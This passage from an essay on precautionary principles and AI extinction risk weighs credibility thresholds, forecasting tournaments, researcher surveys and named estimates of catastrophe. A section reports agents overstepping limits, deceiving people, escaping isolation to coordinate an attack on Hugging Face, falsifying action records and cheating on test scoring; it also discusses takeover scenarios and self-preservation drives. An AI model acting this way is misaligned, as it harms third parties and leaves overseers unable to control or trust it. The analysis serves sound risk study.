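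Gardiner added a fourth condition to Rawls's three, that the outcomes considered must be "realistic", so that only credible threats count. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this the anti-paranoia requirement. Other writers speak of a de minimis rule, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, describe it as the rule that people should ignore threats whose probability falls below some appropriate threshold.

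People disagree about where to put the threshold. Carter and Peterson imagine some evidence that an experimental nuclear reactor will melt down. Regulators can reasonably ask for strong evidence before they act if a meltdown would kill ten people, but much weaker evidence should be enough if it would kill ten billion. But then the evidence required depends on how bad the harm is, and developers and environmentalists often disagree about that. This objection is weaker when the harm is extinction, which both groups would presumably consider about as bad as a harm can be.

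Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts that the standard of evidence should fall as the stakes rise, but only for threats that have already passed a minimum. Otherwise people who fear 5G phone networks could make up for their lack of evidence by predicting more deaths. Critics object that too much then depends on the minimum, since a threat just above it could rule out a whole technology while one just below it would be ignored. Hopster replies that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on either side. This reply helps with AI only if AI catastrophe is one of the clear cases.

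### The dilemma

Anyone who applies Gardiner's principle has to claim both that nobody has reliable information about how likely the catastrophe is and that the threat is credible enough to take seriously. If "credible" means "probable enough", they need at least some of the information about likelihood that they say nobody has. If it doesn't, it is hard to see what separates an AI takeover from an alien invasion, since people can describe both and neither has happened.

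Hopster more or less accepts that credibility involves probability. He argues that someone could express any evidence that a threat is real as a probability, however rough, so he thinks the trigger condition should require probabilities to be unclear rather than absent. This fits the readings on which the available numbers are unreliable or cover a wide range. It rules out the claim that the probability could be anything, though a range from one in a million to nearly 100% would still meet his condition.

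The philosopher David Resnik, by contrast, holds that a threat can be plausible without being even minimally probable, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. There must be scientific arguments for it, which might appeal to its coherence, its explanatory power, or its analogy with known cases. This requirement excludes the aliens, or at least makes them harder to count as a plausible threat. But Resnik allows that people might consider a threat plausible while thinking it almost impossible, and it would be odd to give up a valuable technology because of such a threat. Some of his criteria can even favour the less likely story. One is precision, and a detailed account of how AI takes over is more precise than the bare claim that it will, but it can't be more probable.

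### Upper probabilities

A regulator could call a threat credible if its upper probability, the highest figure she can't rule out, is above a small threshold such as one in a million. Hopster similarly suggests that if a catastrophe's probability could realistically be anywhere from 0.001% to 10%, precaution should focus on the 10%. This test doesn't require an exact probability for the threat, so it is compatible with the trigger condition.

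But ignorance raises upper probabilities, so the less people know about a threat, the more easily it counts as credible. Someone who knows nothing about aliens, for example, can't rule out a 1% chance that they will invade. To exclude an alien invasion, the regulator needs positive grounds for setting a low upper limit on its probability.

Distrust of a model causes a related problem, which Carter and Peterson call a puzzle for the de minimis rule. Suppose a model puts the chance that a new AI system will cause a catastrophe at one in a thousand, and there is only a 10% chance that the model is right. Multiplying the two gives one in 10,000. The less people trust the model, the smaller the danger looks, when a precautionary rule should treat it as larger. The philosopher Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen proposed multiplying the probability of safety instead. Taking 10% of 99.9% gives about a 10%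 chance of safety, which leaves a 90% chance of danger. Carter and Peterson want this result too, but see no reason to prefer his calculation. They argue that putting the burden of proof on developers doesn't justify it, because that determines who must provide the information, not how to combine it.

Both calculations leave out the chance of catastrophe if the model is wrong. If that chance is *q*, the full probability of catastrophe is 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9*q*. Multiplying the danger figure sets *q* to 0, and multiplying the safety figure sets it to 1. Someone who knows nothing about *q* can say only that the probability is between 0.01% and about 90%.

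Hopster defends multiplying the danger figure if the outcome is already the worst realistic one, because weak evidence for a particular disaster makes that disaster less credible. The argument seems right when that evidence is the only reason to fear the disaster, as with a rumour about phone masts. It is less convincing for AI, because refuting one model of how a system might cause a catastrophe doesn't show that the system is safe.

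### Comparisons without numbers

People can often say that one event is more likely than another without giving a probability for either. Stewart, in his objections to precautionary rules, allows for people who can compare some pairs of events this way but not others. But it matters which events they compare, because AI takeover could be more likely than alien invasion even if both are far too unlikely to bother with.

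Rendall argues that for most actions, there is no more reason to expect catastrophe from acting than from abstaining. Climate change is different because there is good reason to think higher concentrations of greenhouse gases are more dangerous than lower ones. This comparison gives us grounds to dismiss many far-fetched scenarios, since someone can usually invent another that points the opposite way.

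It doesn't deal with all of them. Someone might have a vague hunch that visiting aliens would be slightly more likely to destroy the Earth than to save it, and the comparison would then count against television. Rendall doesn't dismiss this as absurd, and points out that the physicist Arthur Compton reasonably considered whether the atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, at odds of around three in a million. But Rendall wants people to use their best estimates of probability, so he can give a tiny difference very little weight, which maximin doesn't allow.

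A more useful comparison is with a danger that has a known probability and societies already guard against, such as the impact of a very large asteroid. Someone who judges an AI catastrophe this century to be at least as likely as such an impact is giving it a probability of at least about one in a million, without saying how much higher. Many people would be comfortable making this judgement about AI but not about aliens. They still need grounds for it, and the obvious place to look is how the catastrophe would happen.

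### Known mechanisms

Hopster's example of a real possibility is the collapse of the West Antarctic marine ice sheet, which could eventually raise sea levels by about 3.3 metres. Scientists understand how melting ice raises the sea, but they can't say exactly how fast the sheet will melt or where the point of no return lies. He lists several things that help show a possibility is real, including an understanding of the mechanism, independent lines of evidence and historical precedents.

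The engineers who warned about *Challenger* could also explain how the shuttle might fail, and they had described the danger in a memo six months before the launch. The link between the experts and the danger is less direct for AI, as Price admits. NASA had a procedure for judging the engineers' advice, although that procedure failed. Writing in 2023, Price thought AI still lacked institutions for judging experts' warnings.

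Price also considers a version of the alien problem that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are large enough, anyone could block anything by describing a terrible enough result. A NASA manager made a similar complaint when he asked the engineers whether they wanted him to wait until April. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That is a fair answer for someone who accepts those numbers, but a defender of a narrowed principle can't easily use it after saying the numbers are missing or untrustworthy.

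A mechanism can also have observed parts and still be fanciful. Television signals do travel into space, and astronomers have found thousands of planets around other stars, but the story depends on hostile aliens, and nobody has observed an alien of any kind. So we need to consider whether the unobserved parts are essential to the story, as well as how many parts have been observed.

### What researchers have observed in AI systems

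Many researchers worry about a scenario in which AI systems become able to carry out long projects on their own. The systems knowingly do things people have forbidden, hide what they are doing, work together and get past security barriers. They then acquire lasting power, and people cannot stop them.

By late 2026 researchers had observed much of the earlier part of this. *Progress Report* (2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, covers March to June. It found agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, completing software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it.

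In a more serious case in July, agents taking part in a security test at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some falsified parts of the record of their actions, though only in small trials, and some risked failing their tasks to get information for the others.

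Their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records, and warned that it made mistakes.

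The later part of the scenario has not been observed, and no AI system has come anywhere near causing human extinction. In its report on the months before the attack, METR wrote that it knew of no agents that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios. It judged that agents inside AI companies could plausibly start a small operation without permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier operations to become much more plausible within months.

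### The sceptics' case

AI agents have now done several things that people used to discuss only as thought experiments, so the earlier part of the scenario is no longer purely hypothetical. In 2023 a *Washington Post* article described existential risk from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk" that came from thought experiments. An editorial in *Nature* the same year criticized "fearmongering narratives" for drawing attention away from present harms.

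A sceptic can accept all this and still say that the step from such incidents to catastrophe is speculative. On this view, citing the incident as evidence of extinction risk is like citing the discovery of distant planets as evidence of an alien invasion. Cheating on a test is not an attempt to seize power, and the agents' ability to break into Hugging Face is poor evidence that they could overthrow a government. The company also cut off their access within days.

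The comparison with aliens goes too far. AI agents exist, large numbers of them have knowingly worked against their developers' wishes, and they are becoming more capable. The July attack shows that they can do serious harm without wanting power, since an interest in test scores was enough. The missing steps are large, but they extend things that agents already do. A regulator who insisted on observing the last step would be waiting for the catastrophe. Precautionary principles are meant to require less evidence than that, though the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they still require some.

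AI catastrophe therefore seems to be a credible threat, and many experts' estimates are a further sign of this. But showing that the threat is credible weakens the strictest form of the trigger condition. Someone who argues from the July attack that a takeover is a real possibility has used evidence about how likely it is, and can't then say that no such evidence exists. They can still say that the evidence leaves a very wide range of probabilities, because nobody knows how to get from the behaviour of agents in a test to a probability of extinction.

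### One system or the whole series

Even if people agree on a threshold, whether AI exceeds it may depend on what they count as a single choice. The philosopher Johanna Thoma has analysed choices that are each nearly harmless but dangerous together, and Vredenburgh applies her analysis to AI. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and developers plan to release a hundred systems, each with an independent 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each system is well below the threshold, but the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9999<sup>100</sup>, or just under 1%, which is well above it.

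Vredenburgh thinks that a regulator who considers the systems one at a time would probably have to approve each of them, because each brings real benefits and adds very little danger. Nearing the threshold needn't stop her, since it is likely to be vague and no single addition seems to cross it. Harm can build up in the same way as probability. Before a financial crisis, many banks gradually become fragile and dependent on one another, though no single bank's decision looks catastrophic, and then a shock brings them down together. AI systems spread across the economy, government and the armed forces might make a society fragile in a similar way.

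Someone who decides by expected value has less trouble with this, at least when the dangers simply add up. She counts a 0.01% chance of a very large loss against each system, so the total is about the same whether she considers the systems singly or together. The problem arises mainly for rules that ignore risks whose probability falls below a threshold.

One sensible answer is to add up the risks of everything a single decision covers. A legislature writing a rule for all hundred systems is making one decision, so it should consider their combined 1% risk. But risks can also be grouped too broadly. Rendall cites an estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction per century, so if everything people do in a century counted as one decision, its risk would exceed any reasonable limit. Vredenburgh expects politicians to group risks too narrowly, as they have with climate change. If a law required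 a separate licence for each system, officials could approve all hundred without anyone having considered the combined risk.

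## Published estimates of AI extinction risk

The figures of 0.38% and 3%, used earlier as the ends of a regulator's range, are the medians of two groups who answered the same question in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Medians in later surveys range from 5% to more than 60%, but the respondents were different and the questions were often about something other than extinction.

### The 2022 tournament

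The Forecasting Research Institute held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records on short-range questions) and 80 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. Over four stages, they made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and revised them. The institute gave prizes for good written explanations to encourage participants to improve one another's forecasts.

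Forecasting contests usually reward people according to what later happens. That works for questions about the next few years, but participants would have to wait decades for a reward on questions about 2100, and they could never collect one for correctly predicting human extinction. For dates after 2030 the institute therefore used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own probabilities and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the experts would say, and they scored higher the closer those predictions were. For example, someone might put extinction at 10% but expect a median of 0.5% from the superforecasters and 4% from the experts. Only the last two numbers would affect her score. The hope is that people who have to predict the conclusions of careful forecasters will think carefully about the question themselves. In an earlier randomised experiment by the method's inventors,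 reciprocal scoring produced forecasts about as accurate as ordinary scoring did.

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce the population below 5,000 by a given date. A separate question defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Rose Hadshar, in an account written with the institute, gives these medians for the two events:

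| Event and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The AI experts' median estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030. Estimates varied much more within each group than between the two medians. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest. All but a couple of the 29 AI experts gave answers between one in a thousand and near certainty.

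Both groups thought extinction much less likely than catastrophe. Teams arguing for low figures pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Teams arguing for high figures answered that a system might make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of something else, such as by cooling it, and that it might need to succeed only once.

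The teams also disagreed about whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would exist by 2070. It defined this as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world as much. On this assumption, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The superforecasters' original estimate was therefore low partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive soon enough. Participants had made their last tournament forecasts by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

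People who were good at predicting others' answers tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. In the top fifth by reciprocal score, the median for 2100 was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among AI experts, though there were only five such experts. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

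The tournament also covered extinction from any cause. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimates of its probability by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The experts here included specialists in nuclear war and disease as well as AI. Both groups gave AI the largest share when the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, so a low estimate did not necessarily mean a lack of concern.

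### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The tournament's 3% estimate came from 29 people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. In October 2023 the team invited people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and about 15% of those they reached took part. The invitation described the subject only vaguely, so that people with strong views on it would not be more likely to respond, and it offered $50 or a donation to charity.

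Unlike the tournament, the survey grouped extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent saw at most one of three versions of the question. The last column of the table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the 25th and 75th percentile answers.

| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Median | Mean | Spread of middle half |
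|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 |

The median estimate for the outcome happening through loss of control of advanced AI was twice the median for AI advances causing it in any way, although one cause can't be more probable than all causes together. Each respondent answered only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but naming a mechanism may make the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a deadline of 100 years made little difference. Either most respondents expected the outcome within a century if it came at all, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

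The means are about two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high figures. If five people answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 17.6%. A newspaper could therefore use the same 1,321 answers to report that AI researchers put the danger at 5% or at 16%, depending on whether it chose the median or the mean.

For a more general question in the survey, respondents had to assume that machines would at some point be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among five kinds of long-run result. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5% and the mean 9%. 38% of respondents gave this result at least a 10% chance, compared with 41% to 51% for the three versions in the table.

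Grace and colleagues had used two of the three versions in 2022, with far fewer respondents, and the results had hardly changed. For the first version, the median was 5% in both years and the mean rose from 15.7% to 16.2%. Over the same period, which included the release of ChatGPT, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved up from 2060 to 2047. Researchers evidently came to expect such machines sooner without becoming much more or less worried about the result.

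### Two camps

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on the reasons for these differences. "P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The 111 respondents were about a tenth of the people Field emailed. Two thirds were academic researchers in AI or related fields, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

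The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first see AI as a tool that humans control. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expect it to develop drives towards self-preservation and power.

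The professions differed most over whether catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers gave that statement an average rating of 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The gap between safety researchers and academics was nearly as wide on whether we can always turn AIs off (1.29 and 2.93), but much narrower on whether drives towards self-preservation will emerge (3.71 and 3.35). Of all respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both statements.

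Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas, including instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. The respondents least worried about catastrophe were also the least familiar with ideas like this, while the most worried knew slightly less than the others about ordinary machine learning. This could mean that the arguments persuade people who encounter them, or that people who are already worried seek them out.

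A survey at a public event offers some evidence for the first explanation. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a moderator then put counterarguments to him. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a questionnaire before and after the event. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the survey, and people who had just listened to him may have felt some pressure to agree,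 although they answered anonymously.

### Estimates from late 2025 and 2026

Metaculus is a website where members of the public make forecasts and build up records of accuracy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025, revised April 2026) reports that in March 2026 its users put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. Metaculus has the same problem with rewards as the tournament, because a user who wrongly predicts survival will never lose points.

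Other recent panels have asked about disasters smaller than extinction. A group at MIT surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current trends continue. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the trade publication IDM, dates the survey's three rounds to late 2025. For comparison, it cites an earlier tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century near 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and the article omits the superforecasters' 0.38%.

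The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the same institute runs with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, is the closest thing to a repeat of the tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that, in the ninth round of questions, they estimated the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population. The tournament's figures for catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, are the right comparison for these estimates, rather than its figures for extinction.

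People who work on preventing human extinction give much higher numbers. At a meeting in February 2026, 59 of them estimated the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

A warning without a number is harder to compare with these figures. Suppose a researcher says only that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This wouldn't strictly be an estimate of extinction risk, because a takeover need not kill everyone, but it would be hard to reconcile with the Metaculus average. If a 3% risk by 2100 were spread evenly over the years, the risk over the next three would be only about 0.12%, which few people would call high. Someone could hold both views only if they thought that a takeover was likely soon and that humanity would almost certainly survive it.

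### Estimates by named people

Public debate often relies on the estimates of well-known individuals. The figures in the table come from two compilations, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) and the 2026 revision of Growiec and Prettner's paper. Both draw on a list kept by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems. The years listed are those of the compilations, and some people gave their figures earlier.

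| Person | Estimate | Year of compilation |
|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher and Turing Award winner | below 0.01% | 2026 |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | 10–20% | 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | 2025 and 2026 |
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher and Turing Award winner | 20% | 2025 and 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI researcher and Nobel laureate | 10–20%; 50% | 2025; 2026 |
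| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 46% | 2025 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 70% | 2026 |
| Dan Hendrycks, head of the Center for AI Safety | above 80% | 2025 and 2026 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety researcher | above 95% | 2025 and 2026 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | 99.9% | 2025 |

These estimates are less precise than they look. LeCun gave no exact figure but said that extinction from AI is less likely than extinction from an asteroid. Based on the crater record, that would mean less than about one in a million per century, far below the 0.01% in the table. Field gives Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, not 99.9%, which makes the chance of avoiding catastrophe ten times as large. The two compilations' figures for Hinton also differ by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

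*The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that many of these people don't say what period their estimates cover, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others mean permanent disempowerment. The list also isn't a representative sample of expert opinion, because people who think the danger is negligible have less reason to publish a number, and some of them object to giving one at all.

### What makes the numbers hard to compare

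Which danger forecasters consider greater can depend on the outcome they are asked about. The tournament's superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 2.13% for AI. But they thought AI more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons.

Definitions also get lost when people repeat a number. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that AI had a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe within about a century. He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive. Growiec and Prettner present his figure as the probability of extinction by 2100. Hadshar sets Ord's estimate beside the tournament's results but warns that Ord's definition is broader and his deadline is 20 years later.

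Some estimates assume that advanced AI will exist, and others include the chance that it won't. Growiec and Prettner show why this matters by splitting the probability of doom into four parts. Let *p*₁ be the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives in the period, and *p*₂ the chance that it then takes over the main decisions. Let *p*₃ be the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start. Finally, *p*₄ is the chance that a system with good goals at first cannot be corrected when they later go wrong. The probability of doom is then

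*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the result is about 19%. The result is also about 19% if AI of this kind is certain to arrive, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are 0.3, and *p*₄ is 0.5. Two people with these views would give about the same answer to a question like the tournament's. But if a survey asked them to assume that such AI will arrive, the first would answer 37.5% and the second 19.5%. Growiec and Prettner chose these values as illustrations, and they know of no survey that has asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

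The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith built up an estimate in a similar way. He gave a 65% chance that it will become possible and affordable by 2070 to build AI systems capable of seeking power and, if so, an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build and use them. He then gave a 40% chance that systems which don't seek power in unintended ways would be much harder to build than ones which do, and a 65% chance that some systems in use would seek power in damaging ways, causing perhaps more than $1 trillion of harm. Multiplying the four gives about 14%. Hadshar lists this among estimates of catastrophe but lists 5% for Carlsmith under extinction, so "Carlsmith's estimate" could mean either figure.

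Kestin and Soares took their question's wording from the 2023 survey but added a condition that is easy to miss. They told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This rules out government intervention, so it probably raises the estimates. It explains only part of the gap between the survey's median of 5% and the Harvard audience's 40–60%, because most of that audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book that predicts extinction.

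Estimates also depend on how respondents are allowed to answer. The Harvard questionnaire offered seven bands, the lowest of which was "under 5%". A superforecaster at 0.38% and an AI expert at 3% would both have chosen that band, and the analysis would have counted each as 2.5%, hiding the eightfold difference that the tournament found between the groups.

Some published percentages are forecasts of people's opinions rather than probabilities of an event. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel once asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" path of progress, and the average answer was 23%. The institute that runs the panel at first reported this as the probability of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after a reader of *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the question was about other people's opinions.

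The largest effect of wording appeared in a survey of college graduates that the institute ran alongside the tournament. Those who saw examples of very unlikely events with their odds before answering gave much lower figures. According to Grace and colleagues, different ways of asking about existential risk from AI produced answers that differed by a factor of almost a million. They think something similar could have affected their own respondents to some degree, though researchers are more used to working with numbers. But their respondents who had thought more about AI risks beforehand tended to give higher figures, so they think further examples would probably not have lowered the answers drastically.

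## Whether the estimates are reliable enough to count

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a careful estimate can be a poor basis for a law. They oppose using the existing forecasts in public policy, so their position is a version of reading (d), on which no available number is reliable enough to justify public action. They don't object in principle to probabilities for one-off events, and they largely agree with Alexander's defence of them. They also accept that companies may find forecasts of AI extinction useful for private decisions.

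They hold governments to a higher standard because governments can restrict what people do. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race owes nobody an explanation, since anyone can ignore the odds. A government that stops a company from releasing an AI model because of a forecast has to justify the forecast to the people who lose out as a result.

### No past cases, no theory, no track record

A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by counting past cases, by calculating from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement. Counting works well for insurers, who estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. The choice is harder in politics. A forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave the eurozone could have compared it with failed negotiations,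 withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Human extinction caused by AI is much further from anything on record. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these cases shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

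Calculating from a theory can give an exact answer. In one Sherlock Holmes story, Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroids are a rare real case. Scientists can estimate how often large ones hit the Earth, and can use data from nuclear weapons tests to calculate how big an impact it would take to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. For AI, people have tried to estimate the computing power a human-level system would need by comparing it with the brain. The assumptions behind these calculations are much shakier, and the result has no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

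That leaves judgement, which the essay calls "feelings dressed up as numbers". Participants in the 2022 tournament wrote long explanations of their forecasts but seldom used quantitative models, especially for what would happen once powerful AI existed. Even a forecaster with a good model would have to allow for the chance that it was wrong, which can't be calculated from the model itself.

People who can't explain their forecasts can still point to their past successes. But few people would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who predicted that aliens would land within a year, because the two kinds of forecast are too different. Narayanan and Kapoor think past successes on other questions likewise lend little support to forecasts of AI extinction. They add that even a long record on rare events would hardly help, and support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters.

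### Forecasters F and G

People usually judge forecasters by one of two scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores nearer to zero are better. The same forecast scores about −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

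Forecaster F in the thought experiment always gives the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. Each answers a different set of questions, and the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is the better forecaster, but their methods differ on only one question in a hundred, and there the scores differ very little. F's average advantage per question is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic rule and 0.0000003 under the Brier rule. Luck affects scores far more, so for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, each would need to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under logarithmic scoring and a trillion under Brier scoring. At ten forecasts a day, a hundred million would take about 27,000 years.

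The essay overstates its case when it concludes that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates very small risks. The huge number of forecasts it calls for depends partly on how the experiment is set up. If F and G answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand forecasts would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. Large exaggerations would take even fewer forecasts to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none happens. If her forecasts were right, the chance of this was only about 5%.

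So a test for exaggeration is possible, but someone would have to collect hundreds of questions about unrelated, unlikely events and wait for the answers. Ordinary track records contain few such questions. A forecaster who passed the test might still be badly wrong about AI, because the test would show only that she judges rare events well in general.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and many forecasters belong to communities where worry about extinction is common. The way forecasts are scored may also raise the estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to err on the high side. If she thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible, she gets the best expected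 score by reporting their average, about 3.4%, though the median is 0.1%.

This last effect isn't clearly a bias, since a Bayesian who found the three figures equally plausible would also use 3.4%. The other suspicions are reasonable, but there could also be biases in the opposite direction. The essay mentions these but sets them aside, arguing that the people who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. That may be a fair rule for a debate, but it isn't evidence that the risk is low.

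### The case for using numbers anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that numbers are clearer than words, as Alexander argued, and can also turn a vague disagreement into one that people can test against events. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%, and that both would be more worried if hackers used AI to shut down a national power grid. The first thinks such an attack very unlikely and would raise her estimate fiftyfold if it happened. The second already expects one and would go only from 10% to 10.2%. If the attack happens, it will count against the first person's view of AI much more than the second's.

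People have also made useful forecasts of events without an obvious reference class. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% thirteen days before the invasion, when some commentators were still predicting that Russia would not invade. But that question was settled within weeks, and thousands of earlier forecasts on world politics gave people a reason to take the forecast seriously.

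These replies are good reasons to ask forecasters for numbers and track how those numbers change. They don't answer the objection about policy, because someone can state an opinion clearly as a probability without giving a legislature a reason to share it.

The law professor Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, answers the complaint more directly. He argues that human extinction by AI has no precedent, but its components do. Somebody has to build a supercapable AI system, the system has to pursue goals that conflict with human ones, and it then has to drive humanity extinct. For the first component, a forecaster can look at the games and tests on which AI already outperforms people. For the second, they can look at cases such as a system that was told to sort data quickly and deleted it all. For the third, they can look at what has happened to other species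 since humans came to dominate the planet, a period in which extinctions have run at 100 to 1,000 times the historical rate. The forecaster then multiplies the three probabilities.

Tokson is right that these precedents are relevant, because they show that none of the components is fanciful, which helps to establish a credible threat. It is much less clear that they yield usable numbers. Humans have driven many species extinct, but not most, and cattle and rats are far more numerous than they would have been without us. A forecaster has to decide which of these facts matters most for humanity's prospects. If each component could reasonably have a probability anywhere between 10% and 90%, their product could be anywhere between 0.1% and 73%.

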